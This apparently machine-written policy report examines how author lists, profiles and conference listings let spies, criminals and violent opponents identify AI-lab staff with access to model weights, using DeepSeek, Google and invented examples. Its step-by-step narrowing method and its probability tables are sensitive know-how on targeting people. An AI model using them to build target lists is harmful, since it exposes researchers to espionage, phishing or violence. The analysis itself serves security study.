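# How public information about AI researchers helps adversaries choose targets, and whether AI developers should hide their staff

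## What the public record shows about an AI researcher

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems sign papers, speak at conferences, keep personal websites and announce job changes, so a stranger can often find out where they work and roughly what they work on. Exposure means the availability of public information that links a named person to an employer, a role or a project. Much of this exposure is necessary for science, since readers want to know whose results they rely on and employers want to see what a candidate has done. But the same information helps people who want to steal from an AI developer or frighten its staff choose their targets. In October 2026, NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, described how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, warns employees about foreign spies who might befriend or seduce them. Staff at Anthropic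 and Google have reportedly received similar warnings.

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence defines open-source intelligence as public information that someone collects and delivers in time to answer a specific requirement (*Signals in the Noise*, 2026). A ranking of the forty people at a company who most probably handle its training code fits this definition, though a researcher's homepage by itself does not. Such a ranking is also a target list, meaning a list of people ranked by how useful it would be to approach, deceive, recruit or harm them. *reconCTI* (2026), a paper on cyber-threat intelligence, points out that gathering public information is legal and takes little effort, and that defenders can also do it to find exposed data before an attacker does.

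Two kinds of asset make an AI developer's staff worth targeting. The first is model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND, an American research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The second is unpublished methods, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call algorithmic insights in RAND's sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. A company can restrict access to the servers that hold its weights, but a method may be in a design document, in code on a laptop and in the heads of the people who worked it out. Some of the most valuable methods are short enough for an eavesdropper to pick up from a telephone call. A thief who has the computing power, data and engineers can use a stolen method in every later model, whereas stolen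 weights provide only one model.

### Identity, affiliation, role and access

An outsider who reads about an AI researcher may learn four separate facts. Her identity is the one person to whom the name on a paper, the nickname on a programming site and the face on a conference stage all belong. Her affiliation is the organisation she works for. Her role is what she does there, such as writing training software or testing models for dangerous abilities. Only some staff have access, which is the ability to reach something worth stealing, such as weights, training code or unpublished methods.

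Access matters most because it limits the harm a person could do, willingly or not. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on personnel security, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as someone who betrays trust through potentially harmful behaviour. The more legitimate access insiders have, the more harm they can cause without obtaining more. Martin and Mercer add that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them, so a job title is a poor guide. Job titles can also mislead about whole departments, because many methods have to reach engineers and information technology staff before anyone can apply them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. A systems administrator who has never published a paper may have access to more than a famous scientist.

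Companies that take security seriously keep a written record of who has access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security. At the third, the company divides sensitive work into compartments, gives each a codeword that describes nothing, and keeps an authorization list for each that shows what each named person may access. No developer has a reason to publish such a list, so someone compiling a target list is in effect trying to reconstruct it from outside, using identities, affiliations and roles. The authorization list also keeps changing, because administrative rights at this level lapse after a set period, and an engineer may lose a privilege within days. From public information, an outsider can rarely do more than estimate the probability that someone has access.

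### Where each fact comes from

The first page of a research paper gives a researcher's name, affiliation, subject and colleagues. MacroPolo (2019), a think tank, used papers from the 2018 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine learning meeting, to establish where the authors came from, where they had gone to graduate school and where they worked. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 Chinese researchers at American organisations who had papers at the 2019 conference. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three were elsewhere, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Both projects measured the movement of talent and reported totals, but to get those totals someone had to find out where each author was, and the second project did this starting from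 papers six years old. Others have since used the author lists of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for similar purposes.

When a developer releases a large model, it often publishes a technical report or a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Some technical reports list the people who worked on the model. An alphabetical list gives their identities and affiliations, while a list grouped under headings such as data, training or evaluation also gives their roles, as confirmed by their employer. Few public documents come so close to showing what a person has access to.

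Personal websites add the researcher's own account of her field, her teachers and her previous jobs. Professional networking profiles give much of the same information with dates, which show who was at a company while it trained a particular model. Both sources are good for finding out where a researcher works but uneven on what she does there, because several AI developers give nearly all technical employees the title "member of technical staff".

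On code repositories, the public sites where programmers share software, contributions show in detail what a person can do, but the person's identity is often missing because an account may carry only a nickname. Working out who is behind the nickname is a form of re-identification. Repositories also sometimes expose the passwords or other secrets needed to get into a system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat a figure from the 2024 report that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes programmers saved to GitHub, a very large site of this kind, contained an unprotected password or similar secret.

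A conference programme lists a researcher's name, affiliation and subject, along with when and where they will appear. An adversary's agent might follow a particular employee to a conference, or go to see who attends. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that dinners and receptions lower people's guard.

Job announcements give a researcher's old and new employers and the approximate date of the move. The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes a blog post in which a researcher wrote that he had left Anthropic for Google and explained why. News of departures is useful to outsiders because people take what they know with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat former employees as a separate risk and observe that many may not recognise that what they know is proprietary.

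The researcher can edit her website and her profile, but the organisers control the conference programme, and she cannot recall every copy of a paper.

### An invented researcher

Tamsin Orrell and her employer are invented. In 2021 she finishes a doctoral thesis on how to keep very large training runs going when some of the machines fail, and the university library puts it online under her full name. Over the next two years she publishes three papers and contributes fixes to a free software package for spreading training across thousands of chips. In March 2024 she updates her networking profile to show that she is now a member of technical staff at an AI developer. She writes nothing about what she does there. That autumn a workshop programme lists her, with the company's name, as a speaker on hardware failures. In 2025 the company publishes a report on its new model that lists her and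 forty others under the heading "training infrastructure".

Orrell gave away no secrets. Her thesis shows the skill, her profile shows that she was at the company before the model came out, and the heading in the report links the skill to the model. People who keep a training run going need access to the training code, and may well need access to the storage where the run saves intermediate copies of the weights. A stranger can therefore conclude that she could probably access both.

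Invented numbers show how quickly the guess hardens. Suppose that the developer employs 2,000 people and that 100 of them can reach the weights.

| What the outsider knows about Orrell | People who fit | Of these, with access | Chance that she has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| She works at the company | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Her job is technical | 800 | 90 | 11% |
| She works on training | 120 | 70 | 58% |
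| Her speciality is keeping training runs going | 40 | 34 | 85% |

The weaknesses in the outsider's method do little to protect Orrell. The outsider has to estimate the middle columns and could be far off, and Orrell may have moved to another team last month. The method also misses many people, since 66 of the 100 who can reach the weights are outside her group of 40. But a target list only has to rank likely people above unlikely ones, and Orrell will still be approached if the guess about her is wrong.

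The FBI gives the same warning about government work in "Safeguarding Our Secrets", which is summarised in SlashGear's *The FBI Warns That Chinese Spies Are Using Job Boards Like LinkedIn*: unclassified information becomes useful to Chinese intelligence when combined with other data. Software can now do much of the combining. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used language models to extract names, locations, affiliations, recent activities and mood from 3,268 posts on 200 randomly chosen public social media profiles. *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026) describes a defensive AI agent for universities that draws up a researcher's vulnerability profile from institutional pages, publication indexes, grant pages and social media. Its designers told it to rely mainly on pages the user supplies and to search very little. Both projects concern deceptive messages,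 so they are better evidence of how easily a profile can be assembled than of how well one predicts access.

### Four kinds of reader

State intelligence services want knowledge that its owners would not sell them, and they prefer a source who will keep supplying it. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, warned that Chinese spies pose as recruiters on LinkedIn and similar sites. The spies choose targets partly by their CVs and by how likely they are to have access to sensitive or non-public information, according to Інше ТВ's *Китайські шпигуни полюють на дані західних працівників через LinkedIn* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the warning. This is the same kind of inference that was made about Orrell, but made for a government. Beijing called the accusations "entirely fabricated", according to Semafor's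 *Intelligence alliance warns of China’s spy recruiting efforts*. The warning dealt chiefly with military staff and holders of security clearances, but also covered academics, journalists and think-tank employees. It is evidence of a recruitment method more than of a campaign against AI companies.

The public evidence is thinner for AI companies. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, cite the case of a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. The case shows that there is interest in such secrets, but not that anyone found the engineer through a public profile. Martin and Mercer give a better reason to expect intelligence services to read staff profiles. They hold that the insiders who could do the most harm are those whom a capable outside power recruits and directs, and that most known insiders turned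 after they had joined. A service that wants such an insider therefore has to find someone who already works at the company. The experts at RAND's workshop on algorithmic insights were likewise most concerned about human intelligence, which works through people rather than computers.

Criminal hackers want money, and they need access more than they need a particular person. A common method is spear-phishing, in which a deceptive message is written for one recipient to get them to open a file, follow a link or give up a password. The recipient's affiliation and a few personal details may be enough to write one, because even an ordinary employee's account can help an attacker reach a more valuable one. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated social engineering, the manipulation of staff into helping an attack, as feasible even for an amateur with several days and $1,000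 to spend, the weakest attacker on a scale that ends with a state operation of 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

Recruiters for rival developers want skilled people, and most of them act within the law. They look at a researcher's role and past work. Access matters to them only indirectly, because someone who ran a training system knows how to build the next one. Researchers have good reason to let recruiters find them, but the employer loses when a researcher who knows an unpublished method leaves.

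Violent opponents of AI want to frighten or injure people, regardless of what those people can access inside the company. They need to know only where someone works and where to find them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whose home was attacked in April 2026, was too well known to hide his affiliation, but thousands of less famous employees could still hide theirs.

The value of leaving information out depends on which adversaries a company fears. Removing the headings from a contributor list makes it less useful to a spy or a recruiter, but not to someone who wants to hurt an employee and doesn't care which one.

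### Three policies

A developer can hide who works for it by keeping staff names out of its publications and asking employees not to say where they work. It can also publish names but not roles, so that contributors get credit without outsiders learning who did what. Or it can publish freely and protect its staff through training, physical security and tighter access controls.

Tighter limits on access to the weights make it harder for adversaries to choose targets, even when everything about a person is public. If only 10 of the 40 specialists in Orrell's group had access, an adversary who knew the same facts about her would put the chance that she has it at 25 per cent instead of 85. Gekker and colleagues note that the 2024 RAND report made reducing the number of people with access a priority.

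Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not choose between the policies, but they place security training and need-to-know sharing at the second of their five levels, a level they think most organisations with sensitive AI techniques could reach quickly. They add review of papers, blog posts and social media profiles only at the fourth, along with strict travel rules and a duty to report personal relationships, and that review covers sensitive content rather than authors' names. They expect security at the fourth level to reshape how an organisation operates. Gekker and colleagues, who favour stricter vetting of staff, concede that overly restrictive personnel security can slow research and make an employer less attractive to the best people.

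## DeepSeek's author lists and China's travel limits

In April 2025, two researchers at Stanford University used the names on DeepSeek's papers to identify the company's most important people. The Chinese developer's R1 model had shaken American technology shares three months earlier, and most of the debate that followed was about its data and computing power. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied where DeepSeek's people had come from. They included a table of 31 names at the end, whereas the earlier studies of conference papers had reported totals.

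Amy Zegart is a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, and Emerson Johnston was then a master's student in international policy. They wanted to change American policy on talent. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), a short version for policymakers, urges the United States to compete harder for researchers and to improve its science education. Neither text is about espionage, but the table lists the people at one company who look most valuable. That makes it close to a target list, and anyone with the same papers could have compiled it.

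### From five papers to 31 names

The five papers came out between January 2024 and January 2025. Three describe DeepSeek's general language models (DeepSeek LLM, V2 and V3), one describes Coder-V2, a model for writing software, and the last describes R1, which works through problems step by step before it answers. Zegart and Johnston counted 223 people credited across the five papers.

Zegart and Johnston looked up each name in OpenAlex, a free research catalogue run by a nonprofit. It lists each author's publications, the number of times other papers have cited them, and the institutions the author has belonged to, with years. The two researchers wrote programs to turn these records into career histories, which showed when a person had moved between China, the United States and other countries. They found usable records for 211 people, and could identify institutions for 201 of them.

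They also counted how many of the five papers each person had signed:

| Papers signed | People |
|---|---|
| Five | 31 |
| Four | 50 |
| Three | 64 |
| Two | 55 |
| One | 22 |

These figures add up to 222, one fewer than the 223 in the text, and the chart's caption also gives 222. The smaller number fits the study's figure of 211, which is 222 minus the 11 people who had no OpenAlex profile. The discrepancy doesn't affect the findings. Zegart and Johnston called the 31 people who had signed every paper the "Key Team".

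Of the 201 people with known institutions, 111 had belonged only to Chinese ones, and 49 had at some point belonged to an American one. Most of the 49 had spent just one year in the United States. The method works equally well on an American company. For comparison, Zegart and Johnston calculated the same citation figures for the 265 people named on the system card for OpenAI's o1 model.

The career histories are much less reliable than the paper counts. Many researchers share a name, especially when Chinese names are written in the Latin alphabet, so a catalogue can easily merge two people into one, and there are signs that this happened. The study finds four DeepSeek authors who had apparently never studied or worked in China, though DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had credited them on its papers. It lists others as currently working at a children's hospital in Boston or at the American branch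 of Otsuka, a drug company. It also names three researchers as examples of people who went to the United States and stayed. However, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) had listed all three as members of DeepSeek's team four months earlier, without the asterisk that marks people who have left.

An adversary who relied on these histories would make mistakes, such as writing to a hospital doctor in Boston about a language model. The count of papers doesn't have this weakness, because it comes from DeepSeek's own lists rather than an outside database. Anyone can use it to decide whom to approach first without knowing where any of the 31 went to university.

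### Why signing every paper suggests importance

Someone named on all five papers was probably at DeepSeek, or working closely with it, throughout the year in which it went from its first large language model to R1. That person has seen which methods the company dropped as well as which it kept. Failed attempts rarely appear in papers, and knowing about them could save a competitor months of work. Working on five models also usually requires access to more code and data than working on one.

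The study contains some support for this reasoning. The median member of the key team had 501 citations, against 249 for all the DeepSeek authors whom Zegart and Johnston could look up, so the 31 were also better established as scientists. The Coder-V2 paper separates four "core contributors" from 35 others. All four were core contributors again on R1, and all four had signed every paper. Here DeepSeek's own judgement of who mattered agrees with the count. (The table of the key team is careless on this point, since it leaves out the core-contributor mark for three of these four people.)

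But the size of the key team depends heavily on one paper. Coder-V2 had only 39 contributors, including all 31 members of the key team, who signed all five papers. At most eight of the 50 people who signed four papers could therefore have worked on Coder-V2, so at least 42 signed every paper except that one. They worked on V2, V3 and R1, and an outsider who wanted R1's methods would have no good reason to rank them below the key team. If Zegart and Johnston had left out Coder-V2, their key team would have had at least 73 members.

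The count also misses anyone who joined late. A researcher hired in the autumn of 2024 could sign at most two of the five papers, however important she was. Systems administrators may sign none, whatever their access. The count may also include people with less access, because DeepSeek credits many kinds of work. It listed one of the 31 partly for data annotation, the labelling of examples for a model to learn from, which may matter a great deal but doesn't require access to the training code.

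Author lists also record past work, so they can't show who works at the company now. The V3 report marks one of the 31 names with an asterisk. That person had already left DeepSeek when Zegart and Johnston published their table, but the table lists her without noting her departure.

### Role headings and asterisks

DeepSeek's own reports provide some of the information missing from the count. They group people by role or importance and mark those who have left.

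| Report | How DeepSeek groups the names | People who have left |
|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | Research & Engineering (148), Data Annotation (30), Business & Compliance (17), two people in two groups | Asterisk |
| R1, January 2025 | Core Contributors (18), Contributors (176) | Asterisk |
| V3.2, December 2025 | Research & Engineering, Data Annotation, Business & Compliance | Asterisk |
| V4, April 2026 | Research & Engineering, Business & Compliance | Asterisk (10 people) |

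The V3 report lists about 150 people, three quarters of those it names, under Research & Engineering. From the headings, an outsider can rule out the lawyers and the annotators, but can't tell who designed the model, who kept the machines running and who tested the result. In the invented case of Tamsin Orrell, the more specific heading "training infrastructure" narrowed the search to a few dozen people.

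DeepSeek, however, named 18 of the 194 people on R1 as core contributors, those most important to a model that competitors around the world wanted to copy. The January 2026 version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes which of them did which work. This is more useful to a recruiter than any count of papers because it connects a named person to a particular method. It is also the fullest scientific credit DeepSeek gives anyone, so the people it exposes most have the most reason to want it.

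An outsider can infer from the asterisks who has probably lost access. Someone who wants to get into DeepSeek's systems can skip those people, but someone who wants its methods may prefer them because they no longer work under the company's security rules. Comparing two reports also shows roughly when people left. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) lists at least five researchers without an asterisk who have one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), so they must have left around the time DeepSeek was finishing V4.

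Journalists quickly used the author lists to track departures. On 28 April 2026, the month V4 came out, TechNode published *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures*. The newsletter techbuzzchina, in *DeepSeek's Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*, counted 391 authors on 27 DeepSeek papers and found that 25 of them, or 6.4 per cent, had left. Two of the 15 people who appeared most often on the DeepSeek LLM, V2 and V3 papers had left. Companies normally keep staff turnover confidential, especially when they are trying to raise money or hire, but DeepSeek's can be estimated from the appendices to its papers.

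Such an estimate is probably too low if it relies on asterisks alone. DeepSeek puts an asterisk beside people who worked on the model in question and then left, so somebody who leaves before work on the next model starts isn't listed in the next report. The member of the key team who had an asterisk in the V3 report is absent from the V4 report. Absence is harder to interpret than an asterisk, since the person might still be at DeepSeek and working on something else.

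Removing a name from one place also doesn't remove it from others. Zegart and Johnston compared the R1 report with its entry in the public archive where DeepSeek posts its papers, and found five people listed in the entry but not in the report. All five have asterisks in the V3 report from a month earlier. Whether DeepSeek dropped them on purpose or by accident, anyone who compared the two versions could see who they were.

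DeepSeek lists a few people by only their initials and surname, which makes them harder to find in a catalogue like OpenAlex, especially if the surname is common. This also disadvantages the researchers, since future employers will have the same difficulty. V4 lists one full name twice in a row, presumably because two colleagues share it.

### The update of June 2026

Johnston and Zegart repeated the exercise a year later for the Hoover Institution in *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (June 2026). They added the V3.2 and V4 papers to the original five, and the number of people rose from 223 to 356, even though they had tightened their rules on whom to include. Because DeepSeek kept naming its staff, at least 133 more people became identifiable in a year.

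The update shows that the company's reliance on people trained in China had hardly changed. Of the 271 researchers with known institutions, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese ones, compared with 55.2 per cent the year before. The number with some American affiliation rose from 49 to 80. These researchers were the most accomplished in the group, averaging 4,108 citations, and most of them were now in China.

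Johnston and Zegart also tested whether a long stay abroad makes people less likely to return. Thirteen researchers had spent five years or more in the United States, and most had gone back to China. Length of stay did not predict who returned. Among everyone who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent had ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has two problems: it trains researchers who then leave, and China now produces many who never come.

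The new figures have the same weakness as the old ones, because a merged record can make a researcher who never left China look like one who came back from America. The data are also less complete. Zegart and Johnston had institutional data for 90 per cent of the people they counted in 2025, but only 76 per cent in 2026. In the first study they thought the people without such data were mostly junior, which would fit a company that had just hired a lot of staff. If so, outsiders know least about the careers of DeepSeek's newest researchers.

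According to the update, the key team still had 31 members, who had now signed all seven papers. They can't be the same 31 people as in 2025, because anyone who signed all seven must have signed the first five, and V4 lists only 30 of the original 31. The update also gives the team's earlier median as roughly 700 citations, where the first study had 501, so Johnston and Zegart seem to have counted the group afresh. Even so, 27 of the 31 people in the first table appear in V4 without an asterisk. An adversary who had copied the names in April 2025 would have had a list that was still 87 per cent correct a year later, at least about who worked at DeepSeek.

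### Permission to leave China

While American researchers were studying DeepSeek's staff to learn how to attract such people, the Chinese government was trying to keep them from leaving or talking. Nearly everything known about the government's efforts comes from anonymous sources.

China's travel limits began as advice. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not forbidden it. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* dates this to March 2025 and lists data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of talent as the reported reasons.

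In May 2026 the advice became a requirement, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Certain people at private companies such as DeepSeek and the technology group Alibaba, including founders, researchers and executives, now needed official approval to travel abroad. Before then, some AI engineers had to report foreign trips to the authorities but did not necessarily need permission. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and China's industry ministry did not respond to requests for comment.

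China had long restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives at state-owned companies. Officials then extended the limits to private firms and began listing individuals for their importance to the country, regardless of seniority or employer. A young engineer who knows how to train a large model cheaply could therefore need permission to travel when her manager does not. Bloomberg's sources couldn't say how many people the rule covered or which roles officials might add later.

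China extended its travel limits to some families in September 2026. According to Bloomberg's sources in The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips abroad. Two of the sources said government departments had already notified several people. It was unclear whether the rule applied to the families of everyone on the list, which officials planned to lengthen over time.

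Separately from these reports, new legal rules on exit bans came into force on 15 September, covering cases from criminal investigations to possible breaches of China's industrial and technological security. China's State Council said the rules were meant to protect national sovereignty, security and development interests, according to the South Korean news report *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026). These rules are public, but the approval requirement for AI staff and their families is known only through Bloomberg. The many other outlets that carried the story were repeating Bloomberg, so their agreement adds little to its credibility. Still, the reports have been consistent over four months, and the practice they describe resembles how China already treats nuclear scientists.

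None of these reports mentions author lists, and there is no good reason to think the lists caused the limits. The advice against American travel dates from March 2025, a month before Zegart and Johnston published. The authorities were already collecting travel plans from some engineers, and the government doesn't need to count papers because it can ask a company who its most important people are. Bloomberg connects the limits to a general fear of losing technology, which grew after the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI firm that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. The Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase and, according to the Financial Times, barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country during its investigation. However, Bloomberg's sources said the travel limits were not necessarily linked to the Manus affair.

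DeepSeek kept publishing the names of its staff, and the state left them public even as it restricted their travel. V4, released in April 2026, listed more than 200 people under Research & Engineering. In June, a month after the first Bloomberg report, the full list also appeared in the public archive, still with its two headings and asterisks.

Leaving the key team's names out of V4 would have protected them very little. By 2026 nearly all of them had been on public papers for more than two years, and Hoover had printed their names in a table. Anonymity would have helped the newcomers, the 133 or more people whom outsiders first saw in V3.2 and V4, but they also had the most to lose by going uncredited because they were the least established.

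Travel limits and hidden names also protect against different things. Requiring approval for travel can keep a researcher away from foreign conference dinners, and it makes emigration difficult. But it doesn't stop anyone from messaging her at her desk, and the sender can still use published names to choose whom to contact. The government's own list would be far more useful to a foreign intelligence service than Hoover's, because officials can find out what each person has access to.

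### What the limits cost

The most direct harm is to hiring. Bloomberg warned in May 2026 that the limits could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff, and that ambitious engineers might have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. If researchers are put on the list because they are important, the safest time to go abroad is before they become important, so a rule meant to keep experienced researchers could lead promising ones to leave.

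People who are already abroad face a similar choice. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that China had done very well at bringing talent home in recent years, but that these returns now looked like "one way journeys". The limits did not surprise him, given what American companies offer. The Hoover update suggests that China has a lot at stake. The 80 people with American experience were the most cited of DeepSeek's researchers, and most of them went back when returning did not yet mean giving up the right to leave. It is uncertain whether similar researchers will return now that it does.

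Extending the travel limits to families makes them an even greater burden, since a researcher who accepts them for herself may not accept them for a daughter who wants to study in London.

Travel limits solve only part of DeepSeek's problem of keeping staff, because many of the companies that want its researchers are Chinese. One of the main contributors to R1 went to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to techbuzzchina, and no exit approval could have stopped that. ByteDance is offering its AI staff special stock options to keep them, and a Chinese robotics start-up has advertised a salary of $18 million for a chief scientist, Semafor reported.

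So far, these drawbacks are forecasts by journalists and academics. No one has published figures on how many researchers have turned down or left a Chinese employer because of the limits. In DeepSeek's reports, at least five researchers gained an asterisk, which marks a departure, between December 2025 and the release of V4. The approval requirement may already have begun during that period, but the asterisks don't show why the researchers left or where they went.

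## How AI developers sign their papers

In July 2025 Google published a report on its Gemini 2.5 models that credited 3,295 people, almost fifteen times as many as DeepSeek had named on its first five papers. DeepSeek sorts its people by type of work, but Google listed everyone in one block under the heading "Contributors", so the list doesn't show what each person did.

A developer can list everyone in one block, as Google did, or group people by role. It can also put a team's name on the first page and list the individuals in an appendix, grouped or ungrouped, or sign with only the company's name. The choice affects how much outsiders learn about who has access, but scientists also rely on author lists to give credit and to find the person responsible for a mistake.

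### Google's block of names

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), by Google's Gemini Team, describes the models as the work of over 3,000 people, including researchers, engineers and operations staff. It states that their names appear in random order, but David Ha, a machine learning researcher, noticed that the initials of the first 43 people spell "GEMINI MODELS CAN THINK AND GET BACK TO YOU IN A FLASH". Slashdot reported this in *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*, relaying a report by Ars Technica.

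After the joke, the order does seem random. Google had posted an earlier version of *Gemini 2.5* (2025) in June, with the same message at the top. The first 43 names are the same in both versions except in second place, where a colleague with the same first name replaced the person originally listed. From the 44th place on, the two orders have nothing in common. Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google, and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI division Google DeepMind, appear in this block, and nothing marks them out from the engineers listed on either side.

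In most machine learning papers, the first author did the largest share of the work and the last author led the group. Outsiders can't infer this from the order of names in Google's report. The order also affects credit in an odd way. The usual citation names the first author, who is listed first at least partly because the message spelled by the first letters of the names starts with G.

Papers can have long author lists for reasons unrelated to security. Slashdot mentions a 2015 physics paper from the Large Hadron Collider with 5,154 authors, whose names and institutions fill 24 of its 33 pages, and a 2021 surgical study with 15,025 authors from 116 countries. Google's list may be long simply because building a large model takes many people, or because it is hard to decide whom to leave out.

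### What other reports show

Google used to give much more detail. Its first Gemini report, *Gemini* (2023), names 34 people who led parts of the work and gives each person's area, such as data, evaluation, infrastructure or "Codebase & Parallelism". It then lists core contributors and other contributors. Google still uses this style at times. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns text, images and other material into numbers for search. The paper lists about 80 core contributors, marks six of them as equal contributors, and names eight leaders separately.

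OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) went further than any of these, grouping staff under headings such as pretraining, vision and deployment, with subheadings as narrow as "Distributed training infrastructure" and "Training run babysitting". By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a date and a change log where a scientific paper would list its authors.

Anthropic published its system card for Claude 4 in May 2025 under the company's name, with no list of authors. Its research papers do list their authors, and several of the older ones explain who did what. Leaving names off a system card therefore does not necessarily mean that a company is hiding its staff.

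*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published in July 2024, has "Llama Team" on its first page and names the individuals in an appendix. Core contributors had worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of the project, and contributors for at least a fifth. The *Qwen3 Technical Report*, published in May 2025 by Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, is signed "Qwen Team" and lists core contributors and contributors at the end.

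| Report | How it names individuals |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4, March 2023 | By role, in narrow groups |
| Google, Gemini, December 2023 | Leads by area, then core contributors and contributors |
| Meta, Llama 3, July 2024 | By share of the project's time |
| Alibaba, Qwen3, May 2025 | Core contributors and contributors |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 system card, May 2025 | No list of authors |
| Google, Gemini 2.5, July 2025 | One block, no roles |
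| Google, Gemini Embedding 2, May 2026 | Core contributors and leadership |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra system card, September 2026 | No authors at the head of the document |

None of these documents gives security as the reason for how it treats names, and no large developer appears to have given that reason publicly elsewhere. Google has not explained why it stopped using the 2023 headings for its main models. It probably was not trying to hide roles throughout the company, since it allowed the list in *Gemini Embedding 2*. It may have wanted to hide them only on its most valuable models, since a search model is a less attractive target for theft than the main Gemini model, but the documents don't show whether that was the reason.

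### How much a long list protects

Whatever Google's motive, a long list of names without roles makes an adversary's work harder. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer credits 3,000 people and that 60 of them have access to the model weights. An adversary who approaches 20 of the 3,000 at random will reach, on average, 20 × 60/3,000 = 0.4 people with access, and about two times in three will reach none.

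Suppose the report also lists 80 people under a heading for training, and 40 of them have access. The same 20 approaches, aimed at people under that heading, reach 20 × 40/80 = 10 people with access, 25 times as many as without the heading.

The difference matters most when an approach is risky. If one person in twenty reports a suspicious approach to the company's security team, an adversary with the long list needs about 50 approaches to reach one person with access, and the chance that at least one is reported is 92 per cent. With the role list, two approaches are enough, and the chance of a report is about 10 per cent. A spy who hopes to befriend an engineer over several months also can't do that with 50 people.

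The long list offers little protection when each approach takes almost no effort or money. An attacker who sends the same deceptive message to all 3,000 people reaches all 60 who have access, although so many messages would also give the security team more chances to notice.

A long author list is worse than a short one against violent opponents of AI, who care only about affiliation. It publishes the affiliation of 3,000 people instead of 80, and many of them work in operations or other jobs where they would never otherwise have been named on a paper. Google's author block conceals roles, but it reveals the affiliation of far more people than any other document in the table.

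### Putting the roles back

The calculation assumes that the adversary chooses at random, but other documents can narrow the choice, including Google's other contributor lists. At least 18 of the 34 people whom the 2023 report named as leads are also in the block of July 2025, including all three data leads and at least five of the eight who led infrastructure or the codebase. Anyone who compares the two reports can match these names to their headings from 2023. The newer list from *Gemini Embedding 2* can be used in the same way, since at least three of its eight leaders are also in the block.

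The report's text further narrows down who might have done the work. It explains how Google's training system keeps running when some of its chips fail, partly credits a control system called Pathways, and cites a 2022 paper on it. The reference lists ten of that paper's authors, and at least four of them appear to be in the block. Google did not say who did this work in 2025, but scientific reports have to cite the earlier work they build on, and that work usually has a short list of authors.

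These matches are weaker evidence than a current heading. The roles in the first report were 19 months old by July 2025, and someone who led the data work in 2023 may since have moved to a team with less access. Someone who designed a system in 2022 may not be allowed to log in to it three years later. A former lead is still a much better guess than a name picked at random.

The invented developer gradually loses its protection. The adversary starts with 3,000 names and removes those whose public profiles show other kinds of work. The adversary then narrows the list further using papers and talks, and finally an old report with headings.

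| What the adversary uses | People left | Of these, with access | Reached in 20 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long list alone | 3,000 | 60 | 0.4 |
| Also networking profiles | 1,500 | 57 | 0.8 |
| Also papers and talks on large training runs | 200 | 40 | 4 |
| Also an earlier report with role headings | 50 | 25 | 10 |

By the last row, the adversary does as well as with the role list of 80. The profiles alone help little, because they mostly remove people who were unlikely to be chosen for long. The specialised papers and the old headings account for nearly all of the improvement. But the adversary now overlooks 35 of the 60 people with access, mostly those who joined recently or have published little.

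Public directories of AI researchers already count how many model reports each person has signed and add a short biography. This saves an adversary some of the months it would take to look up thousands of people by hand. So a long author list mainly slows an adversary down, and it slows the search least for the people with the longest public records.

### What an author list is for

Leaving out names or roles also has drawbacks. Authorship gives people credit for their work and makes them responsible for it. It tells readers whom to ask when they find an error and lets them see whether a writer had a reason to favour one result.

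The best-known rules come from medicine. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) reserves authorship for people who meet all four of its criteria:

- they contributed substantially to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
- they drafted the text or revised it critically for important intellectual content;
- they approved the final version;
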